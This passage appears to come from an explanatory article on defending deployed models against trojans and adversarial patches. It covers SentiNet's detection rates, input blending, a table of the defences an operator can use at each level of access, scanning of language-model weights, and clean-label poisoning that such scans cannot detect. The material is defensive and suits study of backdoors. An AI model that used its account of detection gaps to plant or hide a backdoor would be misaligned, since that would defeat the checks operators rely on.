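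Some test-time checks catch both kinds of attack. SentiNet, a 2018 method that Gao and colleagues compare with their own, finds the part of a picture that most influences the model's answer and pastes it onto other pictures. If the model then gives those pictures the same answer, the patch is suspect, whether it exploits a trojan or an ordinary weakness in the model. SentiNet missed 5.74% of attacks and rejected 6.04% of clean inputs, and it works less well on large patches. Blending should also reveal a strong adversarial patch, but probably not a faint change made for one picture, because it tends to destroy such changes.

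The carmaker can also limit the damage from both without recognising either, for example by having the car check any speed limit it reads against a map before it accelerates.

### Which defences the operator can use

| What the defender has | What the defender can do | Whether the operator can do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs and outputs | Blend inputs, probe the model, limit what its answers can set off | Yes |
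| The weights and some clean examples | Search for triggers, retrain against any it finds | Yes, unless the supplier keeps the weights secret |
| The original model and clean models fine-tuned from it | Compare changes in the weights | Only if the supplier provides them or the operator trains them |
| The training data | Look for poisoned examples and remove them | No, unless the operator collected the data |
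| Records of data sources, training settings and random numbers | Trace a trojan and check how training was done | No |

A customer who uses a language model only through its maker's interface can't run Microsoft's scanner or compare weights, so the customer depends heavily on the maker. An operator with the weights can do much more. It should scan the exact version it will run, then watch the inputs in case the scan missed a trojan. A scan before deployment won't find a trojan that someone later writes into memory. Checks on inputs may still catch its trigger, but the operator has to check the weights while the model runs to find the ones that were altered.

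None of these methods will find the one-picture attack of Shafahi and colleagues, which uses no trigger and leaves the target picture unaltered. The evidence is in the training data, so the operator has to ask the supplier who could add to that data and whether anyone checked the additions.
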